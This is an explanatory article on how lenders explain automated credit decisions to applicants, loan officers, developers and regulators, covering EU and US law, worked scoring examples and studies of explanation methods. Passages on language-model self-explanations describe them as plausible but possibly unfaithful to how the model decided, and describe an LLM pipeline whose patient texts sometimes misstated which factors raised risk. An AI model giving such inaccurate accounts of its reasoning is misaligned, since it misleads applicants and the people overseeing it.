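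The judgments concern letters about an old scoring method. On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a new one, which Hubrig describes as based on twelve supposedly transparent criteria. She argues that the judgments still matter because they interpret the GDPR, which also covers the new score.

### The right to ask the lender

The Consumer Credit Directive gives applicants a more direct claim against the lender. Its rules have applied since 20 November 2026, through the national laws that implement them. Under Article 18(8), the right applies when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, whether or not the lender refuses credit. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so a lender cannot avoid the duty by having a loan officer sign off on the score.

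The applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant about the automated processing and how to contest the result. Because the explanation has to cover the effect on the decision, it should include how the lender used the score as well as how the score came about.

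But the Directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000. Someone refused a store card can therefore demand more of an explanation than someone refused a mortgage. The separate EU directive on mortgages requires a lender to tell a refused applicant that it used automated processing, but includes no comparable right to an explanation.

Germany used the law implementing the Directive to add a provision on scoring to its data protection act. In February 2026 the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) commented on a draft, welcoming the attempt to create legal certainty but criticising a ban without exceptions on using address data. Such a ban would deal with redlining more directly than any explanation. Applicants would no longer need to notice that their address had counted against them, because lenders could not use it.

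### Three audiences in the AI Act

The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It requires different information for different people:

- *Deployers.* Under Article 13, the developer must give the lender instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations and help the lender to interpret its output.
- *Human overseers.* Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that the people who supervise it can understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it.
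- *Affected persons.* Under Article 86, the lender must give applicants "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

Developers also have to prepare technical documentation under Article 11, which lets authorities check the system.

The duty to overseers fits Baum and colleagues' argument that people can take responsibility for a decision only if they can question the advice behind it. But the duty falls on the developer, and the lender has to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. A loan officer who does not understand the model gets no personal right to an explanation.

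Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output. But it applies only if the applicant believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and if no other EU law already provides the same right. It also covers only systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for credit scoring and recruitment. Most diagnostic software is instead classed as high-risk because it is a medical device, so a patient cannot use Article 86 to ask how it contributed to a diagnosis.

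A loan officer might ask a general-purpose language model to draft a memo about an applicant. The model's developer probably did not intend it for assessing credit, and may not have prepared any of the information that Article 13 requires. A lender that uses the model this way can take on the developer's duties itself, although it knows far less about the model.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for credit scoring and other listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. It is unclear whether the delay extends to Article 86. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems and was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but it has little to apply to until the rules defining high-risk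 systems take effect. A lender that already has to answer applicants under the Consumer Credit Directive would lose little by assuming that Article 86 applies too.

### Do existing methods provide what the laws require?

State and colleagues put this question to legal experts. They described a fictional bank that uses a model trained on German credit data to accept or reject loan applicants automatically, and asked the experts to judge its explanations as the bank's in-house lawyer would. The explanations came from SHAP, a feature-attribution method; DiCE, a counterfactual method; and LORE, which gives one rule that accounts for the decision and another that would have led to the opposite decision. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

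The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. They judged an explanation largely by whether it would let a customer exercise their rights. The experts also discussed the conflict of interest between a bank and its customer, although the study assumed that the bank was explaining its model honestly.

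Nine people's opinions do not establish what a court would accept, and State and colleagues designed the study before the Court of Justice had clarified Article 15. Even so, the SCHUFA judgments seem to support the same conclusion. SCHUFA's table of ratings looked rather like the output of a feature-attribution method, and the court wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at the ratings and combined them.

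Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to rank methods by how well they suit each duty in the AI Act. They chose ten methods that recur in surveys of the field and scored each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, which fall under faithfulness, robustness (whether similar cases get similar explanations, and whether someone could manipulate the result) and complexity. A legal expert among them worked out which properties each article requires. For Article 86, for example, an explanation must name the factors that mattered and no others, stay stable, and be short, but it does not have to be complete.

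Each group of properties gets a score, which is the weighted average of its marks divided by 5. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. A method's total is the plain average of the three group scores, or zero if the method produces the wrong kind of explanation. A method that explains only single decisions scores zero for Article 11, which requires a description of the whole system, and a method that shows only average effects scores zero for Article 86. The table applies the Article 86 version of this formula to five of the methods.

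| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A contribution for each input | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short if-then rule | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | A set of rules, selected with SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Counterfactual examples | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | A simple formula for similar cases | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

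SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for Article 11 (0.76). But the totals are easy to over-interpret. Anchors came second for Article 86 despite receiving the lowest possible mark for stability, so it might give the same applicant a different rule on another day. Sovrano and colleagues treat stability as mandatory, but the averaging lets very short rules make up for the lack of it, which a judge would be unlikely to accept.

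The marks are also uncertain. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers revised every one against the literature. The ranking stayed the same when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this did not test the marks. They say a high score does not prove compliance.

The study is most useful for showing that no single method will serve every audience the Act protects. A lender could keep a detailed SHAP analysis in its technical file and give its staff simpler rules, as Sovrano and colleagues suggest. Their scores measure what an explanation contains, not whether anyone understands it. The business team that Evite and colleagues heard about could not follow SHAP charts, and a loan applicant is unlikely to follow them either.

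### Refused borrowers in the United States

Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. The regulation's official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

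If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles the applicant to know which bureau supplied it, to get a free copy and to dispute mistakes. The lender must also disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered it.

These notices are easier to obtain than the European explanations and contain less. Applicants don't have to prove that a score was decisive, and many receive the reasons without asking. But the commentary does not require a lender to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at their address for too short a time. From this reason alone, the applicant may spot that the lender has an old address on file, but cannot tell how much the factor mattered or what would have been long enough. Europeans can ask for more detail about the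 logic, though they usually have to know that the right exists and make a request.

People in the United States can also usually ask a credit bureau for their score and the main factors that lowered it, even if no one has refused them credit, though they may have to pay. Hubrig wants roughly the same for Germany.

Colorado tried to extend the duty to explain beyond credit. As passed in 2024, its AI Act covers important decisions about employment, education, housing, healthcare, insurance and other services as well as loans. After an adverse decision, the deployer would have to give the reasons, say how much AI contributed, and identify the type and source of the data. People could correct wrong data and appeal. The law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets and, unlike European law, has no procedure for a court to examine them. Legislators postponed its start from February to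 30 June 2026, and in April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block it. A lender in Colorado should check the current text, but still has duties under federal credit law.

### Who has a right under which law

The table shows what each group can expect, with the conditions described above simplified. The AI Act column shows what will apply once the postponed duties take effect.

| Audience | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive | AI Act | US credit law |
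|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | How the company used their data, if the decision was solely automated or a bought score was decisive | The logic of the assessment, its effect on the decision, and a review | The system's role and the decision's main elements, if no other EU law provides this | The principal reasons |
| Person with a score but no refusal | Their data, but not how the score works | An explanation, if they applied for credit | Nothing | Their credit file, and usually their score and its main factors |
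| Loan officer | Nothing | Nothing | A system they can interpret and override, if they oversee it | Nothing |
| Lender that bought the system | Nothing | Nothing | Instructions for use | Nothing |
| Regulator or court | Allegedly secret material, to balance the interests | Whatever national law provides | Technical documentation | Records of the decision |
| Person whose data trained the model | Their data and what the company uses it for | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
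| Refused company | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The reasons, sometimes only on request |

The European laws protect individuals, so a small business that trades as a company has no right to learn why a model rejected its loan application, even if its owner's livelihood depends on the loan. People whose data trained the model can find out that the lender holds their data, but cannot demand to know how the model uses it to judge others. Residents of a street also have no right to learn why a route planner sends thousands of cars down it, because nobody has made a decision about any of them individually.

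Criminal defendants can have little right to an explanation, even when their liberty is at stake. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a judge's use of a COMPAS risk score in sentencing Eric Loomis, although the company that made the tool kept its formula secret from him and the court. Loomis could check the answers that went into his score, but not how the tool had weighed them. The court required future presentence reports with COMPAS scores to warn judges about the tool's limitations.

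The loan applicant with the weakest right to an explanation may be someone refused a mortgage by a loan officer who consulted a model but made the decision themselves. The Consumer Credit Directive does not cover mortgages, and Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if the automated score was decisive. Article 86 of the AI Act would give this applicant a right to an explanation, but perhaps not until December 2027.

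## Fitting the explanation to its readers

Once the lender knows its audiences and what the law entitles them to, it has to write the explanations. An explanation can be accurate and easy to read but still useless to the person who receives it. The calculation below shows how this happens, using an invented formula and invented figures for the lender.

### One refusal in numbers

Suppose the lender uses logistic regression with three inputs. Its formula for the risk that an applicant will default, or fail to repay, is:

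z = 0.2 − 0.001 × monthly income + 0.002 × monthly debt payments + 0.9 × missed payments

Here z is the log-odds of default, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment. The lender converts it into a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and refuses anyone whose risk exceeds 40%, equivalent to a z above −0.405.

One applicant earns €2,400 a month, pays €600 a month towards existing debts and has missed one payment. Their z is 0.2 − 2.4 + 1.2 + 0.9 = −0.1. That is a risk of 47.5%, so the lender turns them down.

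### Four explanations of the same decision

The loan officer has to judge whether the score makes sense for this applicant, so the lender gives the officer a feature attribution. For each feature, this is the difference between the applicant's value and the average applicant's, multiplied by the feature's weight in the formula.

| Input | This applicant | Average applicant | Difference × weight | Contribution to z |
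|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 | €3,000 | −600 × −0.001 | +0.60 |
| Monthly debt payments | €600 | €400 | 200 × 0.002 | +0.40 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.9 | +0.72 |

Someone with average figures would have a z of −1.82 and a risk of about 14%. The three contributions add up to 1.72, the difference between that person's z and the applicant's. SHAP gives the same contributions for a formula that adds up its inputs. The officer can see that the missed payment mattered most. If it was the bank's own mistake, z falls to −1.0 and the risk to 27%, and the lender should grant the loan.

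However, the contributions depend on the comparison group. If the average applicant earned €2,200, this person's income would count slightly in their favour (−0.20), even though the formula and their income are the same. The officer therefore needs to know which applicants the chart's average covers.

The applicant gets a counterfactual explanation, which the Court of Justice has suggested may be appropriate. To reach −0.405, z has to fall by a little over 0.305. An extra €306 of monthly income would have been enough, as would €153 less in monthly debt payments. The officer's chart would have been a poor guide to these changes because it shows debt as the smallest contribution, even though cutting debt payments by one euro lowers the risk as much as earning two euros more.

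The developer sees the weights and the model's errors. Under these weights, one missed payment counts as much as €900 of monthly income, and the developer can ask whether that is plausible or a quirk of the training data. To find errors, the developer compares borrowers' predicted risks with how many of them defaulted. If 45% of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 30% to 40% defaulted, the formula would be underestimating their risk. Like any lender's track record, this check leaves out refused applicants.

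The examiner sees approval rates by group. Suppose the lender approves 72% of men and 58% of women. The formula does not use gender, so nobody could discover this gap from the attributions, the counterfactual or the weights. The examiner still has to find out what causes the gap and whether the lender can defend it, because the gap alone does not prove discrimination.

### An error that the explanation hides

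Suppose the applicant earns €2,900 a month, but the lender's records mistakenly list €2,400. With the correct income, z is −0.6 and the risk is 35.4%, so the lender should have granted the loan.

The counterfactual explanation hides the mistake. An applicant who earns €2,900 and reads that €306 more income would have been enough will probably conclude that they need to earn €3,206. The figure for debt payments doesn't indicate the income used. If the lender rewords the explanation to say that an income of €2,706 would have been enough, the applicant, who already earns more, can spot the mistake, as in Buchholz's example of the mistyped income.

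Even the better wording can fail to reveal a mistake. Suppose the applicant earns €2,650 and pays €550 towards debts, so two of the lender's records are slightly wrong. The correct z is then −0.45, and the lender should again have granted the loan. But the applicant earns less than the €2,706 and pays more than the €447 given in the counterfactuals, so neither looks suspicious. A list of the data the lender used (income €2,400, debt payments €600, one missed payment) exposes the mistakes in both cases.

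### What an applicant needs in order to contest a decision

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a similar case. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because of her debt-to-income ratio, but the figure it used is wrong due to a clerical error, an outdated record or a faulty calculation. A counterfactual explanation reveals the error only if it happens to mention the ratio and the level she needed. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply ask her to confirm the data it holds.

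They define contestability as giving someone information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked, which includes asking for a review, a correction or a rerun. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong. The definition assumes a fully automated decision. If a loan officer makes the final choice, the applicant also needs to know how the officer used the score.

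Huang and Grote use *recourse* to mean getting a better decision next time. Like them, Buchholz distinguishes this from contesting the current decision. An applicant who contests a loan decision suspects a mistake, and the lender may not want it found. One counterfactual will rarely serve for both recourse and contesting a decision. "If you had been white, you would have got the loan" is useless as advice but gives the applicant strong grounds for complaint.

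The paper considers three ways a decision can go wrong. Errors in the data, as in Aisha's case, are the easiest to deal with. Discrimination is harder, because many counterfactuals are true of the same refusal. Our applicant would also have got the loan with no missed payment, or with €200 more income and €53 less in debt payments. A lender can pick whichever explanation is least embarrassing, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking. Checking one protected characteristic at a time is also not enough. A model might reject an applicant it would have accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of their own race. With two such characteristics there are three combinations to check, and with five there are 31, even if each has only two possible values.

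A model that uses postcodes in place of race will pass all of these checks, so only the examiner's comparison of groups is likely to reveal that kind of discrimination.

The third problem is that a model may rely on a pattern that holds for most people but not for the person it is assessing. In the paper's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that it would not have done so if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual gives him a good argument against the prediction, provided he knows enough about iron, anaemia and his own condition to see it. This can be easier in lending. An applicant who learns that they would have been approved with €153 less in debt payments may well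 know that their car loan ends next month.

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the subject and the statistics. The applicant, rather than the lender, then chooses the counterfactuals. The limit is needed because someone who collects enough answers can reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. The lender's formula contains four numbers, so four well-chosen questions reveal all of it if each answer includes the estimated risk. If the answers are only "yes" or "no", it takes about ten questions to locate the income threshold to the nearest euro within a range of €1,000.

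People can also waste their questions. An applicant who does not know that the lender recorded €2,400 has no reason to ask what would happen at €2,900. The case worker is meant to help with this, much as a doctor knows what to ask about an unexplained headache. But case workers cost money, and well-off applicants may be better at using what they learn to game the system. The paper leaves open how much cost is tolerable. For a store card, the list of recorded data probably gives applicants most of what they need at almost no cost. Questions and a case worker seem easier to justify for a mortgage.

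### What one explanation reveals about the model

An applicant who learns that €306 more income would have been enough will naturally assume that €400 more would have been too. This is true with the lender's formula, but Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that such conclusions are unsafe with many other models.

Their test starts from what the reader already knows about the kind of model involved. F_predict is the set of all models of that kind that would have given this applicant the same output, and F_explain is the subset that also fits the explanation. The explanation is *informative* if narrowing F_predict to F_explain rules out some pattern of outputs for other people. Formally, Pr(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0, where S is a random sample of other cases and "|S" means that only the outputs for that sample are considered.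 If the explanation is not informative, the only certain conclusions the reader can draw about other cases are those they could have drawn from the output alone.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how fast the output changes with each input) | Any smooth function | The slope is limited and cannot change too fast |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
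| Anchor (an if-then rule that usually holds) | A decision tree of any depth | The depth is limited, or the rule always holds |
| Counterfactual (some case with the opposite result) | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The depth is limited, or the output changes only slowly and the reader also gets the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | None of these | Always, for these kinds of model |

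A linear formula is the ideal case, because someone who knows that z is linear and learns the applicant's z and the three weights can work out z for anybody. Günther and colleagues contrast this with a linear formula that has wiggles too small to matter to anyone's score. The gradient at one point is then useless, because it may reflect a wiggle instead of the overall trend.

An ordinary counterfactual fails for a similar reason. It describes a single point, and a complicated model could approve the applicant at €2,706 and refuse them at €2,800. The *nearest* counterfactual is more informative because any smaller change would still have led to a refusal, but a larger change might also have failed. In practice, software usually searches for a fairly close counterfactual and cannot guarantee that it is the nearest.

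The negative results for single explanations also hold for any finite number of them (for anchors, if the rules do not overlap). This weakens the proposal for repeated questions but does not defeat it. An applicant who asks whether a different address would have changed the decision needs one fact about one alternative application, and the answer supplies it. The theorem matters more to applicants who want to plan their finances around the answers.

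The theorems concern what readers can conclude with certainty, not how often explanations mislead, and a real credit model may behave much more smoothly than the worst case. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful rules of thumb for debugging, but they worry about high-stakes decisions, where people expect to rely on what they read. They propose telling the reader something about the model as well. For example, a lender that has built its model so that extra income never raises the estimated risk can add that any income above €2,706 would also have been enough, if nothing else had changed. A lender that cannot promise this should say that it has checked only that one figure.

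### Giving reasons instead of describing the model

Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the technical explanations lenders send to consumers are tools for engineers. He calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with the law but the consumer learns nothing useful. When he and a colleague showed lawyers passages in which an AI system had marked the most influential fragments, the lawyers were unsure what to make of them because they were used to facts, evidence and arguments.

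Górski relies on a distinction between how someone arrives at a conclusion (the context of discovery) and the reasons that support it (the context of justification). Like Zerilli and colleagues, he points out that nobody asks about a human decision-maker's neurons. People expect legal reasons from a judge. A Polish court that follows an expert's opinion must still justify its own judgment, and he thinks a bank that follows a credit score should do the same. The justification should set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument connecting them to the decision.

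For our applicant, it might read like this:

> We estimate a 47.5% risk that you would not repay this loan. We do not lend when the risk is above 40%, because our losses would then raise the cost of borrowing for everyone. The estimate uses three facts: your income of €2,400 a month before tax, your debt payments of €600 a month and one missed payment. The missed payment counted most against you. If any of these facts is wrong, or if there is something else we should know, you can ask us to review the decision.

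The letter gives the lender's reason for refusing people with this score, which neither the attributions nor the counterfactual could supply. It also lists the data, but contains no formula.

Górski acknowledges that bias and intuition can sway judges but do not appear in their written reasons. A lender could likewise write a persuasive letter about income when the model's decision depended on something else. Fleisher and the Court of Justice would both reject such a letter. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods. He admits that these models could produce convincing falsehoods, and is working on adding logical rules written by experts to reduce the risk.

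Justification therefore cannot replace explanation altogether. Someone at the lender needs a faithful account of what the model did in order to write an honest letter, even if the applicant never sees that account. Górski is convincing about what the letter should contain.

### Choosing inputs that people understand

The words "before tax" are important in that letter. Suppose the formula uses income before tax, and the €2,400 is the applicant's take-home pay. If the lender lists it only as "monthly income", the applicant will probably think it is correct. Huang and Grote say that confirming the data is guaranteed to reveal any error, but this is true only if the applicant understands what each item means.

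*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check this before anyone builds the model. The researchers asked 1,440 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, about nine inputs that AI systems use in medicine, hiring and lending, including debt and credit scores. Each person rated three of the inputs by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a five-point scale. Statistical analysis reduced the statements to eight for numerical inputs and nine for inputs that sort people into categories. Some statements concern what the input means and how it is measured, such as "I know what this feature measures", and the rest concern its relation to the outcome, such as whether the input is important for it.

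A lender could give the questionnaire to a sample of applicants and, among inputs that predict default about equally well, prefer those that score higher. If the lender has to keep an input that scores badly, it knows to define that input in the letter.

The scale measures whether people think they understand an input, and they may be wrong. An applicant could agree that they know what "monthly income" represents but have the wrong kind in mind. The second group of statements also includes "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome". Someone may understand why a lender uses postcodes and consider it unfair, and their answer would lower the score for understandability. A focus group suggested asking whether people know how a change in the input would affect the outcome, which is close to what a refused applicant most needs to know. That question was included in a draft but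 is not in the final scale.

### Rewriting one explanation for different readers

Writing separate letters, charts and reports for every decision takes time, so developers have begun to automate it. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, built a system called XstrAI that turns the same SHAP attributions into different texts for patients, clinicians and data scientists. It works in four steps:

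1. A fixed record, the "explanation card", stores the prediction, the attributions, the meaning of each input and limits on what the text may claim.
2. A language model called the Framer plans the text for one kind of reader, including its order, tone and warnings.
3. A second role, the Narrator, writes the text from the card and the plan.
4. A Reviewer, which runs on a different language model, checks the draft against the card. It also checks whether the draft suits the reader and avoids medical advice. It can send the draft back up to twice.

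In one case, the Reviewer caught an error in a draft explanation for a stroke patient. The draft listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had lowered the estimate.

The researchers tested XstrAI on models that predict diabetes and stroke, and compared it with 11 other set-ups. Three AI judges matched the text to its intended reader in all 208 cases. In their rankings, XstrAI came first for clinicians and patients but third for data scientists, behind two set-ups that used a single prompt. The judges disagreed a good deal about what suits clinicians. Fifteen people, five from each group, also rated XstrAI's texts. The "patients" were people without medical or technical training.

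| Measure | Patient version | Clinician version | Data scientist version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 162 | 151 | 232 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 12.1 | 17.1 | 15.7 |
| Agreement on the inputs' values (0 to 1) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Agreement on whether each input raised or lowered the risk | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agreement on the order of importance | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
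| Readers' rating for understandability (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Readers' rating for usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

The agreement scores compare the text with the card, using a language model to extract the claims. The patient version scored zero on values because XstrAI leaves them out by design. It also reorders the inputs by design, moving those that a patient can change, such as body mass index, up by 0.62 places on average and others, such as age, down by 0.31. The low score for direction is more worrying, though some texts may have been vague about it rather than wrong.

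Simpler language does not seem to require this loss. When the researchers just asked a single language model to write for patients, the texts scored 0.99 on direction. One of the two models they tried also wrote at grade 10.4, a lower reading level than XstrAI's. The AI judges still preferred XstrAI's patient texts, so their preference is not a good guide to faithfulness. The human raters found XstrAI's texts fairly clear, but testing whether they drew the right conclusions from them would take a different kind of experiment.

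The choices that XstrAI makes for patients could harm applicants if they were used to explain a loan refusal. If the explanation left out the recorded values, an applicant who earns €2,900 would never learn that the lender had used €2,400. If it listed debts and income above the missed payment because the applicant can change them, the applicant would get useful advice for next year but would be misled about why the loan was refused.

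### Asking a language model to explain itself

A lender that uses a language model to assess applicants could also ask the model to explain its assessments. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that such self-explanations are highly plausible and may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but can still help people to act. They sound plausible partly because language models tend to agree with people and produce coherent text. The paper cites studies in which people found a model's reasons persuasive even when its prediction was wrong. Laypeople are especially easy to mislead in this way. A doctor may notice a flaw in an explanation that a patient finds convincing because of its technical terms.

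It is also hard to test whether a self-explanation is faithful. A common method is to remove the words the explanation lists as important and see whether the model's answer changes. But a language model may make up for the missing words with what it learned in training, and some models keep predicting the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses it. Removing a comma can also change an answer, so a change does not prove that the missing words mattered.

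*From Plausible to Actionable* therefore recommends that researchers also test whether self-explanations lead to better decisions. It adds that they still need to test for faithfulness, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. More practically, it suggests using the language model mainly to put the results of a more faithful method into words, with restricted instructions, a fixed format and a final check. It also suggests treating a model's reasons as arguments for a person to weigh. A medical system, for instance, could list the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

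Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, use an imaginary clinic to show what is missing from a chatbot's reasons. The clinic sends patients with chest pain to a heart specialist the same day if they score at least two points. Patients get one point for an abnormal heart trace, one for raised troponin (a sign of heart damage) in the blood and half a point for being over 65, and lose a point if there is a clear cause unrelated to the heart. One patient has 1.5 points while the blood test is pending and 2.5 once it comes back raised, and anyone in the clinic can check why the decision changed. A chatbot given the same facts also offers sensible reasons, but when the doctor asks what would happen if only the blood test were different, it answers that this depends on the overall picture.

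For Pafla and colleagues, a system is explainable if people can change something and anticipate the effect. The lender's formula meets this standard, but a chatbot that gives reasons on request usually does not. The clinic is only an illustration, and the prediction experiments showed that self-explanations carry some information. Still, a loan officer can use the formula to calculate the effect of another €500 of income, which they cannot do from a chatbot's reasons.

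### What must stay the same in every version

Most applicants couldn't use log-odds, so a plain letter helps them. But as Günther and colleagues point out, presentation can't supply information missing from an explanation, and rewriting can lose some of what was there. The lender should therefore decide which facts each version must keep before writing it. A refused applicant's version must keep the recorded data, the main reason for the refusal, and whether each fact counted for or against the applicant. Its length, tone and vocabulary can vary freely.

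For a formula this simple, the lender does not need a language model. A program can do the arithmetic and put the figures into a letter that a person has written and checked once. If the credit model is more complicated and a language model drafts the text, a program can still compare every figure and every stated direction with the stored record before the letter goes out. The lender may also want to give applicants advice, starting with what they can change. This advice should have a separate heading from the reasons for the refusal, or our applicant may conclude that their debts were the main problem when it was the missed payment.

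## Testing whether the audience has understood

The lender now has a letter for refused applicants and a chart for its loan officers, but it does not know whether either works. Experiments suggest that asking readers whether an explanation was clear is a poor test, because people often feel they understand an explanation that they have misread. They can also prefer an explanation that leaves them worse at catching mistakes.

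### Five things to measure

| Measure | Example at the lender | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | Applicants rate how clear the letter is | Readers do not feel lost | Whether they are right |
| Prediction | Loan officers guess the model's score for a new applicant | They know how the model behaves in cases like these | Whether they would notice a bad score |
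| Error detection | Officers look for mistakes that the lender has planted in some files | They can find mistakes of this kind | Whether they would look on a normal working day |
| Appropriate reliance | Officers decide a mixture of cases with sound and faulty scores | They follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong | Whether the explanation helped, or they already knew enough about lending |
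| The real task | An applicant gets a wrong figure corrected | The explanation works together with everything around it | Which part failed, if the applicant does not succeed |

The Feature Understandability Scale, like most customer surveys, measures how well people feel they understand. Testing people on the real task comes closest to what the lender wants to know, but they can fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation. For example, an applicant may spot the wrong income and then give up because nobody answers the phone.

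Measuring reliance requires two scores. Suppose a model is right in a share *a* of cases. People follow it in a share *F* of those cases, and correct it in a share *C* of the cases where it is wrong. Their accuracy is then:

accuracy = a × F + (1 − a) × C

If the lender's model is right about 90% of applicants, an officer who always follows it is also right 90% of the time. An officer who corrects half of the model's mistakes but wrongly overrules 6% of its correct scores is right 89.6% of the time. Their overall accuracy is almost the same, but only the second officer helps applicants the model has misjudged, such as someone with a mistake in their file.

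Trust, an attitude that people report, can diverge from reliance, which is something they do. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 papers, nevertheless puts them in the same group of outcomes.

### When a readable model hides its mistakes

The classic experiments on this subject predate explanations written by language models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear formula. The formula had either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were almost always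 identical, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-input formula with its weights were the best at predicting its output. They also said they were slightly more confident in it than people who saw the eight-input black box were in theirs. But they did not follow the predictions any more closely, although both groups would have made better estimates for ordinary flats by accepting them.

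The participants then saw a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overestimated the price. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The result was the same with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the experiment measured how far they then moved towards its prediction. For example, someone who first says $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway, a "weight of advice" of 0.5. The two-input formula with visible weights had no more influence than the eight-input black box. This time, though, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

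In the last experiment, with 800 people, some participants were warned that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who got no warning, people who could see the model's weights again made smaller corrections to its prediction, but the warning essentially removed this difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had distracted people from the flat itself.

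A loan officer could make the same mistake. An officer who has memorized the lender's formula could predict every score and still overlook a note in the file that a missed payment was the bank's error. The experiments suggest two simple precautions: having officers record their own view before they see the score, and flagging unusual applications.

Seeing the weights can hinder a user who is trying to judge one case but help a developer who is looking for weaknesses. The researchers themselves used the weights to work out which flats the formula would get wrong, so the results are not a reason to hide weights from everyone.

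### How a test can favour the wrong explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish tests in which the intended users do the real task from cheaper ones in which lay people do a simplified task or nobody takes part. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) checked whether a simplified task produces the same results as a real one.

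Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its decisions with either photographs of four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In a simplified task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, and 62% of them preferred the photographs. In a more realistic task, 102 people made their own decisions about the food. Of the 65 who received explanations, 63% preferred the list of ingredients and 65% trusted it more.

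However, the list made people worse at catching errors. When the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with the photographs and only 48% of the time with the list, yet they felt they understood both about equally well. Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, because people followed correct advice slightly more often with the list (81% against 78%). The formula above gives an overall accuracy of 74% for the photographs and 73% for the list.

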